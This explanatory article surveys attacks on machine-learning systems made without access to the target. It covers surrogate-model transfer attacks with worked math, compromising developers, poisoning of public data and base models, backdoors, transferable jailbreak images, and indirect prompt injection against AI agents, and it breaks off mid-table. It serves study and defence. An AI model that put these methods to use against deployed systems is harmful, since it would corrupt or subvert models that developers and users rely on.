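# Attacking machine learning systems without access to them: guessed models, compromised developers, and tampered public models and data

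## How a model can be attacked without access to it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Such a system runs on a model, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An attacker can therefore craft inputs that the model gets wrong or tamper with the examples before training begins, as well as break into the computer it runs on. Much of this needs no contact with the running system. An attacker can practise on a similar model, break into the organisation that makes the target model (the one they want to fool or corrupt), or alter the public models and data that its makers start from.

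Early research in the field dealt with spam filters and computer worms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known attack on training data to 2006, when researchers fed misleading traffic to software that wrote detection signatures for worms. In 2013 other researchers found that slight, calculated changes to a picture could make a deep neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, misidentify what the picture showed. More than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning appeared between 2021 and July 2024.

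### From scraped text to a working classifier

An insurer might want software to sort incoming letters into claims, complaints, invoices and suspected fraud. Training a language model from scratch would cost far too much for this job, so the insurer would adapt one that a research lab has published.

The lab first scrapes text from millions of web pages, using a program that visits the pages and copies what is on them. It then picks an architecture, which sets how many layers of arithmetic the model has, how they connect and what each one computes. Training means finding good values for the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that the architecture leaves blank.

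Call the weights θ, and write f(x; θ) for the model's output on an input x. A loss function L(θ; x, y) gives a high number when the output is far from the right answer y. The gradient of the loss, ∇θ L, has one entry per weight, and each entry measures how fast the loss climbs as that weight increases. Training moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction, on one batch of examples after another:

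θ ← θ − η ∇θ L(θ; x, y)

where η is a small number that fixes the size of the step.

The lab first trains the model at length on general text, which is called pretraining. The model learns to predict the next word, so the text supplies the right answers and nobody has to label anything. The lab saves the weights to a file, called a checkpoint, and uploads it to a model hub, a public repository such as Hugging Face from which anyone can download it. Others can then use it as a base model, a starting point for their own models. An engineer at the insurer downloads the checkpoint, attaches a final layer with four outputs, and trains the model with the same update rule on 20,000 old letters that clerks have sorted by hand. This second, smaller round of training is called fine-tuning. The engineer then deploys the model on a company server, where it gives each new letter a number from 0 to 3.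 A short list in the surrounding software maps each number to a category, such as 0 for a claim and 1 for a complaint.

Different people can alter the classifier at each step, and most of them are strangers to the insurer.

| Step | What an attacker could change | Who is in a position to do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scraping | The text | Anyone who can post on or edit the pages; whoever buys a web domain that the dataset still points to; the dataset's curators |
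| Pretraining | Training code, weights | The lab's staff; authors of the software libraries it uses; the firm that rents it computers |
| Publication | The checkpoint and the files beside it | The owner of the hub account, or a thief with the password; the hub's staff |
| Fine-tuning | Letters, labels, weights | Clerks and contractors; an outside training firm; customers, whose letters become training data |
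| Deployment | The model file, the list of labels, the server | Administrators; software suppliers; intruders |

The table includes web domains because publishers of large datasets often distribute a list of addresses instead of the content itself. Vassilev and colleagues explain that a person who buys one of the listed domains can decide what later downloaders receive. The data, models, code, services and people in the table make up the classifier's supply chain.

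### What the attacker can see

"Access" can mean knowledge of a model or power to change it. The usual levels of access describe knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers separately by knowledge and by power. For example, a forum user whose posts end up in the training text has some power over the model but no knowledge of it.

An attacker with white-box access knows the architecture and the weights. They can then reuse the machinery of training for a different purpose: they hold θ still, take the gradient with respect to the input x, and adjust the input until the answer changes. A standard formulation from 2013 looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong answer t:

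minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ; θ) = t

For a photograph, the perturbation δ is a faint pattern spread over the pixels. Text is harder to alter because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can, so the attacker has to search for word substitutions that preserve the meaning.

An attacker with query access can submit inputs and read the answers but cannot see the weights. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and observing how the scores change. If it returns only labels, the attacker can still trace the boundary between labels. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

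An attacker with no access can't see the model's weights or its outputs. For example, a fraudster can mail letters to the insurer but never sees the scores its classifier gives them. The attacker may still send the model an input in the end, but prepares it without learning anything from the model. Vassilev and colleagues apply "black-box" both to attackers who can query the model and to attackers who know nothing about it, whereas a black-box attack in the strict sense excludes queries. They use "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. A fraudster who finds out which public base model the insurer downloaded has roughly this kind of knowledge.

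Attacking a model is harder without access to it. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes what a team mostly from Microsoft Research learned from attacking deployed systems with millions of users. The team's attacks seldom worked the first time, even though it had complete knowledge of the software and the models. An outsider may get only one attempt and no report of the result, and so has to do the trial and error elsewhere.

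### Three routes

An attacker can guess at the target model by taking or training a surrogate, a model that does a similar job. They build a white-box attack on the surrogate and send the result to the target. If the attack also succeeds there, this is called transfer. Transfer occurs because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between their categories, though how often it works depends heavily on the attack method and on how similar the two models are.

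An attacker can also compromise the model's developer, using methods that are not specific to machine learning. A fake login page that captures an engineer's password, or an unpatched server, may be enough. Once inside, the attacker can replace the model's weights or copy them to gain white-box access.

The remaining route is to alter the data or base model that the victim's model is built from. The attacker plants text on pages that a lab will scrape, or uploads an altered base model and waits for someone to download it. The insurer then brings the alteration into its own systems. The attacker may not know in advance who the victim will be, and can't be sure the alteration will survive fine-tuning. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which it did.

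An attacker can combine these routes. For example, they could steal the password to a lab's hub account and replace its checkpoint with a tampered one, compromising the lab to reach every other organisation that builds on its model.

### Changed inputs and changed models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The model itself is unchanged. If a fraudster rewords a letter until an insurer's classifier classifies it as an ordinary claim, reinstalling the classifier from a clean copy won't correct the mistake.

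In data poisoning, the attacker changes the model by planting or altering training data, so that training fits the weights to the bad examples along with the good. Vassilev and colleagues also count direct edits to the weights as poisoning, and call this model poisoning. The crudest kind of data poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, and ordinary monitoring usually catches it. A targeted attack makes the model give wrong answers on a few chosen inputs.

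A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger (a pattern, word or circumstance), which makes it harder to notice. The backdoored classifier passes the insurer's tests because it sorts normal letters as well as a clean one would, but it misfiles letters with, say, a certain footer layout. The attacker has to tamper with the training and later supply an input that contains the trigger, but an outsider can do the second step simply by posting a letter.

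Real cases of poisoning exist, although Vassilev and colleagues consider it difficult outside the laboratory because it requires influence over training. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within 24 hours. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its filter. In both cases the developers kept updating a released model on whatever the public sent in, so attackers could influence its training just by sending messages. The insurer's classifier would be vulnerable to the same attack if the engineer retrained it every month on new letters.

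Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs, but they can calculate this rate in different ways. For example, if the classifier misfiles 100 of 1,000 test letters before any attack, an attack might make it misfile 450 of the other 900, with 180 of those going to the category the attacker wanted. One paper could report a success rate of 50%, counting any error among the letters the model originally filed correctly. Another could report 20%, counting only the intended error among those letters, and a third could report 55%, counting all misfiled letters, including the original 100. Allowing several tries per letter would raise all three figures. Vassilev and colleagues do not include the term in their glossary, and they note that results in the field are "routinely incomparable" because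 reliable benchmarks are lacking.

### What the attacker wants

The attacker's aims are mostly the familiar ones in computer security. They may want to cause wrong outputs, such as a fraudulent claim being classified as routine, which security specialists call a violation of integrity. They may want to disrupt the service, which is called a breakdown of availability. Poisoned training data could make the classifier so unreliable that the insurer switches it off, and certain inputs can make a model use far more computing time than normal. They may also want to steal data, such as the customers' letters or the model's weights. An attacker who cannot query the classifier is unlikely to extract private data from its answers, so they would mostly have to steal files from the maker or hide code in something that the maker will download and run.

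For generative models, which produce text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which the attacker wants the model to do something its developer has blocked. A model that only sorts letters into four categories offers little scope for that.

### Where NIST's taxonomy puts the routes

NIST first published its taxonomy in January 2024 and replaced it in March 2025. The later edition sorts attacks by the type of system (predictive, like the classifier, or generative), the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* described the treatment of supply chains as one of the significant changes, with separate parts on poisoned data and poisoned models because many developers now build on other people's base models. NIST's page lists a corrected file from April 2025,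 and no newer edition had appeared by October 2026.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers guessing the model in a passage on transfer, under evasion, its name for attacks that use adversarial examples. It covers tampering with public models and data under poisoning and supply chain attacks. It has no proper category for compromising the developer, because it is deliberately limited to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves conventional attacks on the surrounding platforms to other taxonomies. Vassilev and colleagues do cite studies of real vulnerabilities which suggest that defenders should consider models, data, software, networks and storage together. But a reader who treated the taxonomy as a complete list of the dangers would miss compromising the developer, which requires the least knowledge of AI of the three routes.

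In December 2025, NIST issued a preliminary draft that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI, as Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* reported. It also plans guidance on responding to incidents that involve training data, models and the AI supply chain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Both add to the taxonomy without replacing it.

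### Schneier's argument

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on computer security, argued in 2020 that the conventional break-in is the attack to worry about, in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* on his site Schneier on Security. Researchers had by then made a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier identified as a gun from any angle, and had put stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Schneier asked what would happen if somebody hacked into the system and switched the labels "gun" and "turtle". The model would still match pictures to categories, and nothing in the software would detect that the names were wrong. In the insurer's case, the attacker would edit two lines of the list that turns 0 to 3 into words. The attack requires no gradients, and it would work just as well on a model with perfect resistance to adversarial examples.

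Schneier's wider argument draws on cryptography. Mathematicians have spent decades breaking ciphers, but attackers outside universities and intelligence agencies mostly bypass them, because the surrounding computers, networks and people are much weaker. He expects attackers to treat machine learning the same way. An attacker who could steal a model through thousands of careful queries could steal it more easily from the machine that stores it.

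Schneier concedes, though, that attacks through the model may scale better than hacking does. Hackers have to work on one target at a time, which takes expertise and effort and forces them to choose their victims. Some mathematical attacks on ciphers avoid that limit, since an eavesdropper can collect everybody's traffic and decrypt it at leisure. Attacks through the model fall somewhere between the two. The attacker uses the system as intended, which is safer than breaking into it.

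The essay offers an analogy and no count of incidents. Evtimov and colleagues lend it some support from direct experience. In the systems they examined, unsophisticated attacks were more probable than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop, and many weaknesses lay in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Their evidence comes from one company's systems, and they give no figures either. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case with figures, in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring images, with no sign of optimisation. The sample could not settle whether attackers mostly use such simple methods, because the detector would not have marked an attack as uncertain if the attack had made it confident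 in a wrong answer.

Swapping the labels is also easy to detect, because the model then classifies every turtle as a gun and the first person to check the output will notice. An attacker who needs the damage to last has a reason to prefer a backdoor, although that, unlike swapping labels, takes some mathematics.

Schneier expected the variety of machine learning systems to limit how far any one attack could spread, since there would probably be many more of them than there are encryption algorithms. Developers have since built many applications on a few base models, and a flaw in a base model can reach everything built on it, so his concession about scale matters more now than it did in 2020. An attack can also combine the two kinds. The thief with the hub password gets in by conventional means but may leave behind a backdoor that no conventional scan of the software would find.

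## Guessing the model and attacking a copy

An attacker who can neither see nor query the target model has to build the attack on a surrogate. Call the surrogate's weights θₛ and the target's θₜ. The attacker takes an ordinary input x with the right answer y and looks for the change δ that makes the surrogate most wrong, while keeping every coordinate of δ (every pixel, in a picture) within a small limit ε:

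maximise L(θₛ; x + δ, y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The attacker then sends x + δ to the target. The attack has transferred if f(x + δ; θₜ) is no longer y. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t minimises L(θₛ; x + δ, t) instead.

In the 2013 white-box formulation, the attacker looks for the smallest change that works. Without access, the attacker can't check whether a small change has worked on the target, so it makes sense to fix the size in advance and do as much damage as that size allows.

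The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θₛ; x, y))

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (Miller and Vosoughi, 2020) also uses an iterative version, which takes 20 smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each one and trims any pixel change that exceeds the limit. The extra steps raise the surrogate's loss further, but some of that increase depends on quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share.

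One remedy is to attack several surrogates at once. With K of them, the attacker maximises the average loss:

maximise (1/K) Σₖ L(θₖ; x + δ, y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

A change that exploits something all the surrogates share raises every term of the sum, while one that exploits a quirk of a single surrogate raises only that surrogate's term.

### A linear example

Suppose a fraud check scores greyscale photographs of 100 by 100 pixels, so each input has 10,000 coordinates. The score is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … , and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

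An attacker with full knowledge raises the pixels that have positive weights and lowers the others. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the score. Nobody would notice one change, but 10,000 of them move the score by 2.

Now suppose the attacker has only a surrogate, and its weights have the same sign as the target's for 60% of the pixels. Changing the 6,000 pixels where the signs match raises the score and changing the other 4,000 lowers it, for a net increase of 2,000 × 0.0002 = 0.4. This is a fifth of the increase possible with full knowledge. Random noise of the same size moves the score much less because its effects mostly cancel out. Its average effect is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02. The surrogate therefore moves the score by 20 of these standard deviations, and even one that matched only 51% of the signs would move it by 0.04, or two standard deviations.

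In general, a surrogate that agrees on a share p of the signs achieves 2p − 1 of the full effect, and its advantage over noise grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. The same 60% agreement on an input with 100 coordinates would give an advantage of only two standard deviations. This helps explain why so much of the research is on images, which have many coordinates that an attacker can change slightly.

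An increase of 0.4 is enough for the attack to work on a photograph whose score was 0.3 below the threshold, but not on one whose score was 1.5 below. An attacker with full knowledge of the model would have succeeded on the second photograph too. Because success varies by photograph, researchers report transfer as a rate over many inputs.

Combining several surrogates can strengthen the attack. In the same example, if three surrogates each agree with the target on 60% of the signs and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote agrees on 64.8% and moves the score by about 0.59. Real surrogates often share training data and so make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the gain.

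### Copies trained with the target's help

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues attacked image classifiers that MetaMind, Amazon and Google hosted online. They assumed the attacker knows nothing about the model's weights, architecture or training data, but can submit inputs and read the labels the model returns.

They used those labels to train a surrogate, which they called a substitute. For a model that reads handwritten digits, the attacker might start with ten pictures of each digit and get the target's label for each picture. The attacker trains the substitute on these labels, then shifts each picture in the direction that changes the substitute's output fastest. The target labels the shifted pictures, which doubles the training set, and the cycle repeats. The aim is to find the target's decision boundaries with as few queries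 as possible, and the substitute itself need not be very accurate. Substitutes trained on the target's labels for random noise failed to learn.

MetaMind's model misclassified 84% of the adversarial examples built on the substitute. For Amazon and Google, the team's substitute used logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, and the rates were 96% and 89%. The team had trained the target models through its own accounts and reported the attacks to all three companies. The number, type and size of the substitute's layers had relatively little effect on success.

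These experiments became a standard demonstration of black-box attacks, but they aren't strictly black-box, because the target labelled the substitute's training data. They would have failed against a service that blocked queries from strangers. An attacker who can't query the target needs labelled data from somewhere else and can't adjust the substitute to match the target's particular mistakes.

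Miller and Vosoughi tested this stricter case. They trained surrogates on CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, and saved a copy after every pass through the data. Attacks built on partly trained surrogates transferred better than attacks built on finished ones. One of the stronger iterative attacks cut the accuracy of a separately trained target of the same design to 16% when built on a finished surrogate, and to 2% when built on a partly trained one. Against GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture, it cut accuracy to 27% and 6% respectively. The best stopping point was the same for nearly every target, so an attacker could find it by testing attacks on their own models.

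The gains were smaller on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, and sometimes disappeared for one surrogate architecture. More importantly, the surrogates and targets were trained on the same public dataset. An attacker rarely has the target's training data, so these results are closer to a best case than to a typical outside attack.

### Why attacks transfer

The linear example assumes that the surrogate agrees with the target on more than half the signs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) offers one explanation for this agreement. According to the summary in *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), models learn some features that people can see and others that people can't, and both kinds correlate with the right label. For example, a classifier might rely on a faint texture that tends to appear in photographs of dogs. The texture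 helps it recognise dogs, but a small perturbation can erase the texture or add it to a photograph of a cat. Another model trained for the same task tends to learn the same texture because it is useful there too, so the perturbation also fools that model.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis et al., 2019) explains transfer through gradients. As Djilani and colleagues summarize it, an attack transfers better when the surrogate's gradient points in a similar direction to the target's, and when the loss changes smoothly around the input. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. In the linear example, agreement on 60% of the signs gives a cosine of 0.2.

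The surrogate's complexity affects how smooth its loss is. A very complex surrogate can have a jagged loss, with small peaks that reflect accidents of its own training. An iterative attack climbs one of these peaks and stops there, but the target has no peak in the same place. Miller and Vosoughi explain that their partly trained surrogates have a less curved loss, so the attack follows broader slopes that other models share. Papernot and colleagues also found that their substitutes' gradients were correlated with the target's.

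The two explanations fit together, since models that rely on the same features tend to have similar gradients, but neither is settled. Djilani and colleagues list ten theories of transfer and point out that researchers tested most of them with large perturbations on undefended models.

### Targets trained to resist

Adversarial training is the most consistently successful defence against adversarial examples. It picks weights that give a low loss on the training examples even after an attacker has altered each one as harmfully as the limit allows:

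minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ; x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

The developer attacks their own model at every step of training and then trains it on the altered inputs. A texture that an attacker can erase stops being useful, so the model learns to rely on it less.

Djilani and colleagues tested how well transfer works against such models. They ran 13 attacks, nine that rely only on surrogates and four that query the target, against two versions of the same classifier, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a limit of 4/255, or four steps on the 255-step scale, and counted any change in the model's answer as a success. Most attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time against the ordinary model. LGV, one of the strongest surrogate attacks, succeeded about 90% of the time against it, but none of the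 nine surrogate attacks, including LGV, did better than 3% against the adversarially trained model. The best result against that model was 16%, from Square, which uses queries and no surrogate. When the team raised the limit to 16/255, only three attacks passed 20% against this kind of defence, and all three query the target.

An attacker can respond by choosing a surrogate that has also had adversarial training. This helps because the gradients of robust models resemble each other even when their architectures differ. Against one of the most robust image classifiers available, the success rate of a surrogate attack called GHOST rose from 0.5% to 8% when it used a robust surrogate. The average gain against robust targets was about six percentage points. Against the ordinary classifier, though, robust surrogates lowered the success rate by 35 points on average, so a wrong guess about the target's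 training can make the attack much less effective.

One defended system in the study combined a robust model with an ordinary one. It ranked second on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with white-box attacks, but did worse than much older defences against several surrogate attacks. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the surrogates resembled the system's ordinary model. A ranking based on white-box attacks is therefore a good but imperfect guide to resistance against transfer attacks.

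### Pictures that commercial models misread

Most commercial models today take both pictures and text and answer in sentences. The attacker's surrogate is usually much smaller, with a different design and different training data. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) tested attacks under these conditions, using three ordinary image classifiers as surrogates against five commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The commercial models classified 79% of the clean pictures correctly. An attack from 2018 lowered that only to 75%, while one from 2023 lowered it to 57%.

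Making a model give one chosen wrong answer is harder than making it give any wrong answer. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that its method, when used against Claude 3.5, produced some error in 67% of cases and the intended error in 26%. For M-Attack, an earlier method, the figures were 52% and 7%.

Targeted attacks have nevertheless become much more effective. M-Attack's surrogates are image encoders, models that turn a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. The attacker alters one picture until its encoding resembles that of another, matching small cropped regions as well as the whole. If the attack transfers, a commercial model asked to describe the altered picture describes something like the other one. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which introduced the method, claimed success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

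*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) compared such methods on newer models. Its own method, VISTA, adds a step before the attack: it covers parts of the picture with grey patches, asks a model to describe what is left, and records which patches change the description most. It then concentrates the perturbation in those regions. One version queries an open model, Qwen3-VL, and never contacts the target, while the other queries the target itself. The paper tested each method on 100 pairs of pictures with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

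| Attack | Queries to the target | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AttackVLM (2023) | None | 2–4% | 1–2% | 0–3% |
| M-Attack | None | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | None | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA, questions to an open model | None | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, questions to the target | 121 per picture | 97% | 85% | 70% |

On GPT-5 and Gemini, the last four rows differ by less than the statistical uncertainty. Removing the extra step lowers VISTA's success on Claude from 70% to 19%.

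These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had a language model rate how similar the target's description was to a description of the attacker's chosen picture, and counted a score of 0.3 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a success. Human judges mostly agreed with the result. But at a threshold of 0.5, the querying version's rates fall to 69%, 59% and 31%, and at 0.8 to 28%, 29% and 7%. The version without queries got GPT-5 to mention all three keywords assigned to the chosen picture only 19% of the time. So the target usually describes something related to what the attacker wanted, but much less often describes the whole scene.

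Perturbation size matters just as much. At 4/255, the limit that RobustBench uses, the querying version succeeded in 26% of attempts on GPT-5, 11% on Gemini and 1% on Claude. The high rates for commercial models and the low rates for robust classifiers therefore come from different tests and can't be compared directly.

Newer models are still vulnerable. According to *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), M-Attack succeeded only 24% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, but its successor, M-Attack-V2, reached 76%. Both succeeded more than 85% of the time on Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered pictures and their captions together, and found that an existing attack fooled two small GPT-4.1 models about 69% of the time and two small GPT-5 models 33% and 47% of the time. Some developers' newer models therefore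 resist existing attacks better, but the GPT-6 Luna result suggests that the improvement may last only until somebody publishes a better attack. Nearly all of these figures come from researchers testing their own methods, who have an incentive to find settings in which those methods work.

### Pictures that fail to unlock a model

Results are much worse for attackers who want a picture to act as a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce material its developer has blocked. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried this on more than 40 open models that read pictures and text. They optimised a picture to make the attacked model likely to give harmful answers to a range of requests. The picture always worked on that model, usually within 500 optimisation steps, but had little or no effect on any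 other, even one with the same image encoder or language model.

A picture made to attack eight models at once worked on all eight and took about as many steps to make as a picture for one model, but it failed on every model outside the group. Transfer appeared only between nearly identical models, such as versions that had started from the same weights and trained on overlapping data. Schaeffer and colleagues cautioned that their failure to find transferable pictures, despite serious effort, does not prove that none exist.

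*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) found much the same on commercial systems. Its picture raised GPT-5's rate of harmful answers only from 24% to 26%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers less often with the picture than with no attack.

To explain why this fails when attacks on image classifiers transfer so well, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that transfer depends on whether an attack changes the input or the model's internal representation of the input. They imagine two networks that give the same output for every input. The first turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and computes its output as w · φ(x). The second stores the same information in different coordinates, as Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix such as a rotation, and compensates with the weights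 Qᵀw.

If the attacker changes the input, both networks respond identically because they compute the same function. If the attacker instead adds δ to the internal numbers, the first network's output moves by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. These are equal only if the two sets of coordinates happen to line up along w. For a random rotation, the effect on the second network averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√H times the effect on the first. With H = 10,000 this is one hundredth, so even perfect knowledge of the first network's internals gives the attacker no more effect on the second than random noise had in the linear example.

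Gupta and colleagues checked this on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Perturbations of the pictures transferred with little loss, but perturbations of the internal layers mostly didn't. They argue that many vision-language models treat a picture more like a change to an internal layer than an input, because an adapter converts the encoder's output into numbers for the language model, and each developer's adapter does this differently. When the team skipped the adapter and optimised directly on the numbers that enter the language model, the attacks transferred.

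Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation and that their experiments covered only models with adapters. The theory also can't mean that pictures never transfer, since M-Attack and VISTA rely on pictures that do. A plausible reason for the difference is that those attacks change what the picture appears to show, which many encoders represent in similar ways, whereas a jailbreak has to change how the language model behaves after it processes the picture.

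### Text attacks on language models

Gupta and colleagues' account implies that text attacks should transfer between models, because text reaches every language model as text. They optimised text strings against pairs of open vision-language models and tested them on 14 others. The success rate for a single string ranged from 0% to 100%, and tended to be higher on models built around the same language model.

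Among commercial systems, attacks transfer better from resistant models to weak ones than the other way round. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public competition in which entrants hid instructions in material that an AI agent, a model that can take actions for its user, would read while working. The organisers then tried successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models.

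This differs from image classifiers, where a robust surrogate made attacks on ordinary targets less effective. For language models, a resistant surrogate seems to produce more effective attacks on all targets. But it is harder to get, because the most resistant models in the competition were commercial ones with secret weights. An attacker who wants to practise on one has to query it, and its developer may notice.

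An attack tuned on one model can fail on a closely related one, depending on the software around the model. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tested attacks that plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, tuning them on GPT-5-mini and then replaying them unchanged on GPT-5. With one kind of memory, the success rate fell only from 80% to 70%. With another, it fell from 85% to zero, apparently because that memory stores only text in a precise format and the attack had to be adjusted to each model.

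### What secrecy and adversarial training buy

Keeping a model's architecture secret weakens attacks built on a guessed model but doesn't make them useless. In Miller and Vosoughi's ImageNet tests, attacks built on a partly trained surrogate reduced accuracy to 2% on a target with the same architecture and to 18% on a GoogLeNet target. *ADVEDM* (2025), a study of attacks on models that guide robots, reports that its two methods lost roughly 20% and 30% of their success when moved from a gray-box setting to commercial models about which the attacker knew nothing. Some of that loss may reflect other differences between the models. Secrecy helps even less if the developer fine-tuned the target from a public base model, because the attacker can download the same one.

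Developers can also refuse, limit or monitor queries, and they have more reason to do so if their model is already robust. VISTA gained only four to six points from querying its targets, which were vulnerable even without queries. Against adversarially trained classifiers, the most successful attacks used queries.

Developers may also gain from hiding whether they used adversarial training, since using the wrong kind of surrogate makes the attack much less effective. The benefit disappears if the attacker can send two versions of the picture, one made with each kind of surrogate.

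Adversarial training reduces the damage an attacker can do with a good guess about the model, so it still helps if the model's details become known. On ImageNet, the best model in Djilani and colleagues' study still classified about 60% of photographs correctly under a strong white-box attack with a limit of 4/255. An attacker with full knowledge could therefore still fool it often, but surrogate attacks that were built on ordinary models and used no queries changed its answer only about 1% of the time.

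The main drawback of adversarial training is the extra computation. If the developer runs a ten-step attack on every batch, each update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Miller and Vosoughi also list lower accuracy on clean inputs as a drawback. Djilani and colleagues reply that very large models trained on heavily varied data no longer lose this accuracy, though publishing such models also gives attackers better surrogates.

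The protection covers only the kind of change the developer trained against. A model trained to withstand small changes to every pixel may still fail on a sticker, a crop or a reworded letter. The strong results are also for image classifiers. Djilani and colleagues left out large general-purpose models such as GPT and CLIP, and say research on making those models robust is still at an early stage.

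## When the private model was built from a public one

When a company builds its private model by fine-tuning a public one, an attacker can download the public model and have a large part of the private system. Fine-tuning leaves many of the weights unchanged or nearly unchanged, so the attacker can compute gradients through the public copy almost as if they had white-box access to the private model. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) does not classify this as a transfer attack in the full sense, because the two models share parameters. The attacker lacks only the layers the company added, its fine-tuning data, and any changes fine-tuning made to the rest of the model.

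### Frozen layers

Suppose the insurer's engineer trains only the new final layer and freezes the earlier ones, leaving their weights as the lab published them. Freezing saves computing time and works with little data, so it has long been a common default for image classifiers.

Write T(x) for the list of numbers that comes out of the last frozen layer, and g for the private layers after it. The classifier computes

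f(x) = g(T(x))

The private layers receive T(x) and nothing else. If the attacker finds an input x′ that gives the same list as some other input z, so that T(x′) = T(z), then

f(x′) = g(T(x′)) = g(T(z)) = f(z)

This is true for every possible g, so the attacker doesn't need to know the private weights, the training letters or even the names of the categories. If the insurer would file letter z as a routine claim, it will file x′ as one too. The attacker can also check the match on their own computer, because T is public.

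An exact match is rarely possible when x′ has to look like an innocent original x, so the attacker looks for a close one:

minimise ‖T(x + δ) − T(z)‖ subject to a limit on the size of δ

How close T(x′) must be to T(z) depends on the private layers, g. Suppose a change of one unit in T(x) can move any of g's scores by at most L. Then each score differs between x′ and z by at most L·‖T(x′) − T(z)‖, and the two inputs get the same label if this bound is less than half the gap between z's highest and second-highest scores. The attacker knows neither L nor the gap, but can make a shared label more likely by choosing a z that is a clear example of its category.

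If the engineer fine-tunes all the layers, T becomes a private function T′. Write Δ(x) = T′(x) − T(x) for the change at input x. Then

T′(x′) − T′(z) = [T(x′) − T(z)] + [Δ(x′) − Δ(z)]

The attacker can shrink the first bracket but can't compute the second, so even a perfect match on the public copy doesn't guarantee a match on the private model. The attack may still work if fine-tuning changed the model only slightly, or changed it in much the same way for both inputs.

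### The early demonstrations

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, tested the idea on four image classifiers. The face classifier started from VGG-Face, a public model trained on 2.6 million pictures of 2,622 people, and learned to recognise 65 other people. For each task, the team attacked the most accurate version of the classifier, so the number of frozen layers varied. They drew 1,000 random pairs of pictures, altered the first of each pair until its internal representation resembled the second's, and counted how often the private classifier gave it the second picture's label. When the goal was to cause any error rather than a specific one, they tried five possible second pictures and kept the closest match.

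| Task | Frozen layers | Intended error | Any error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
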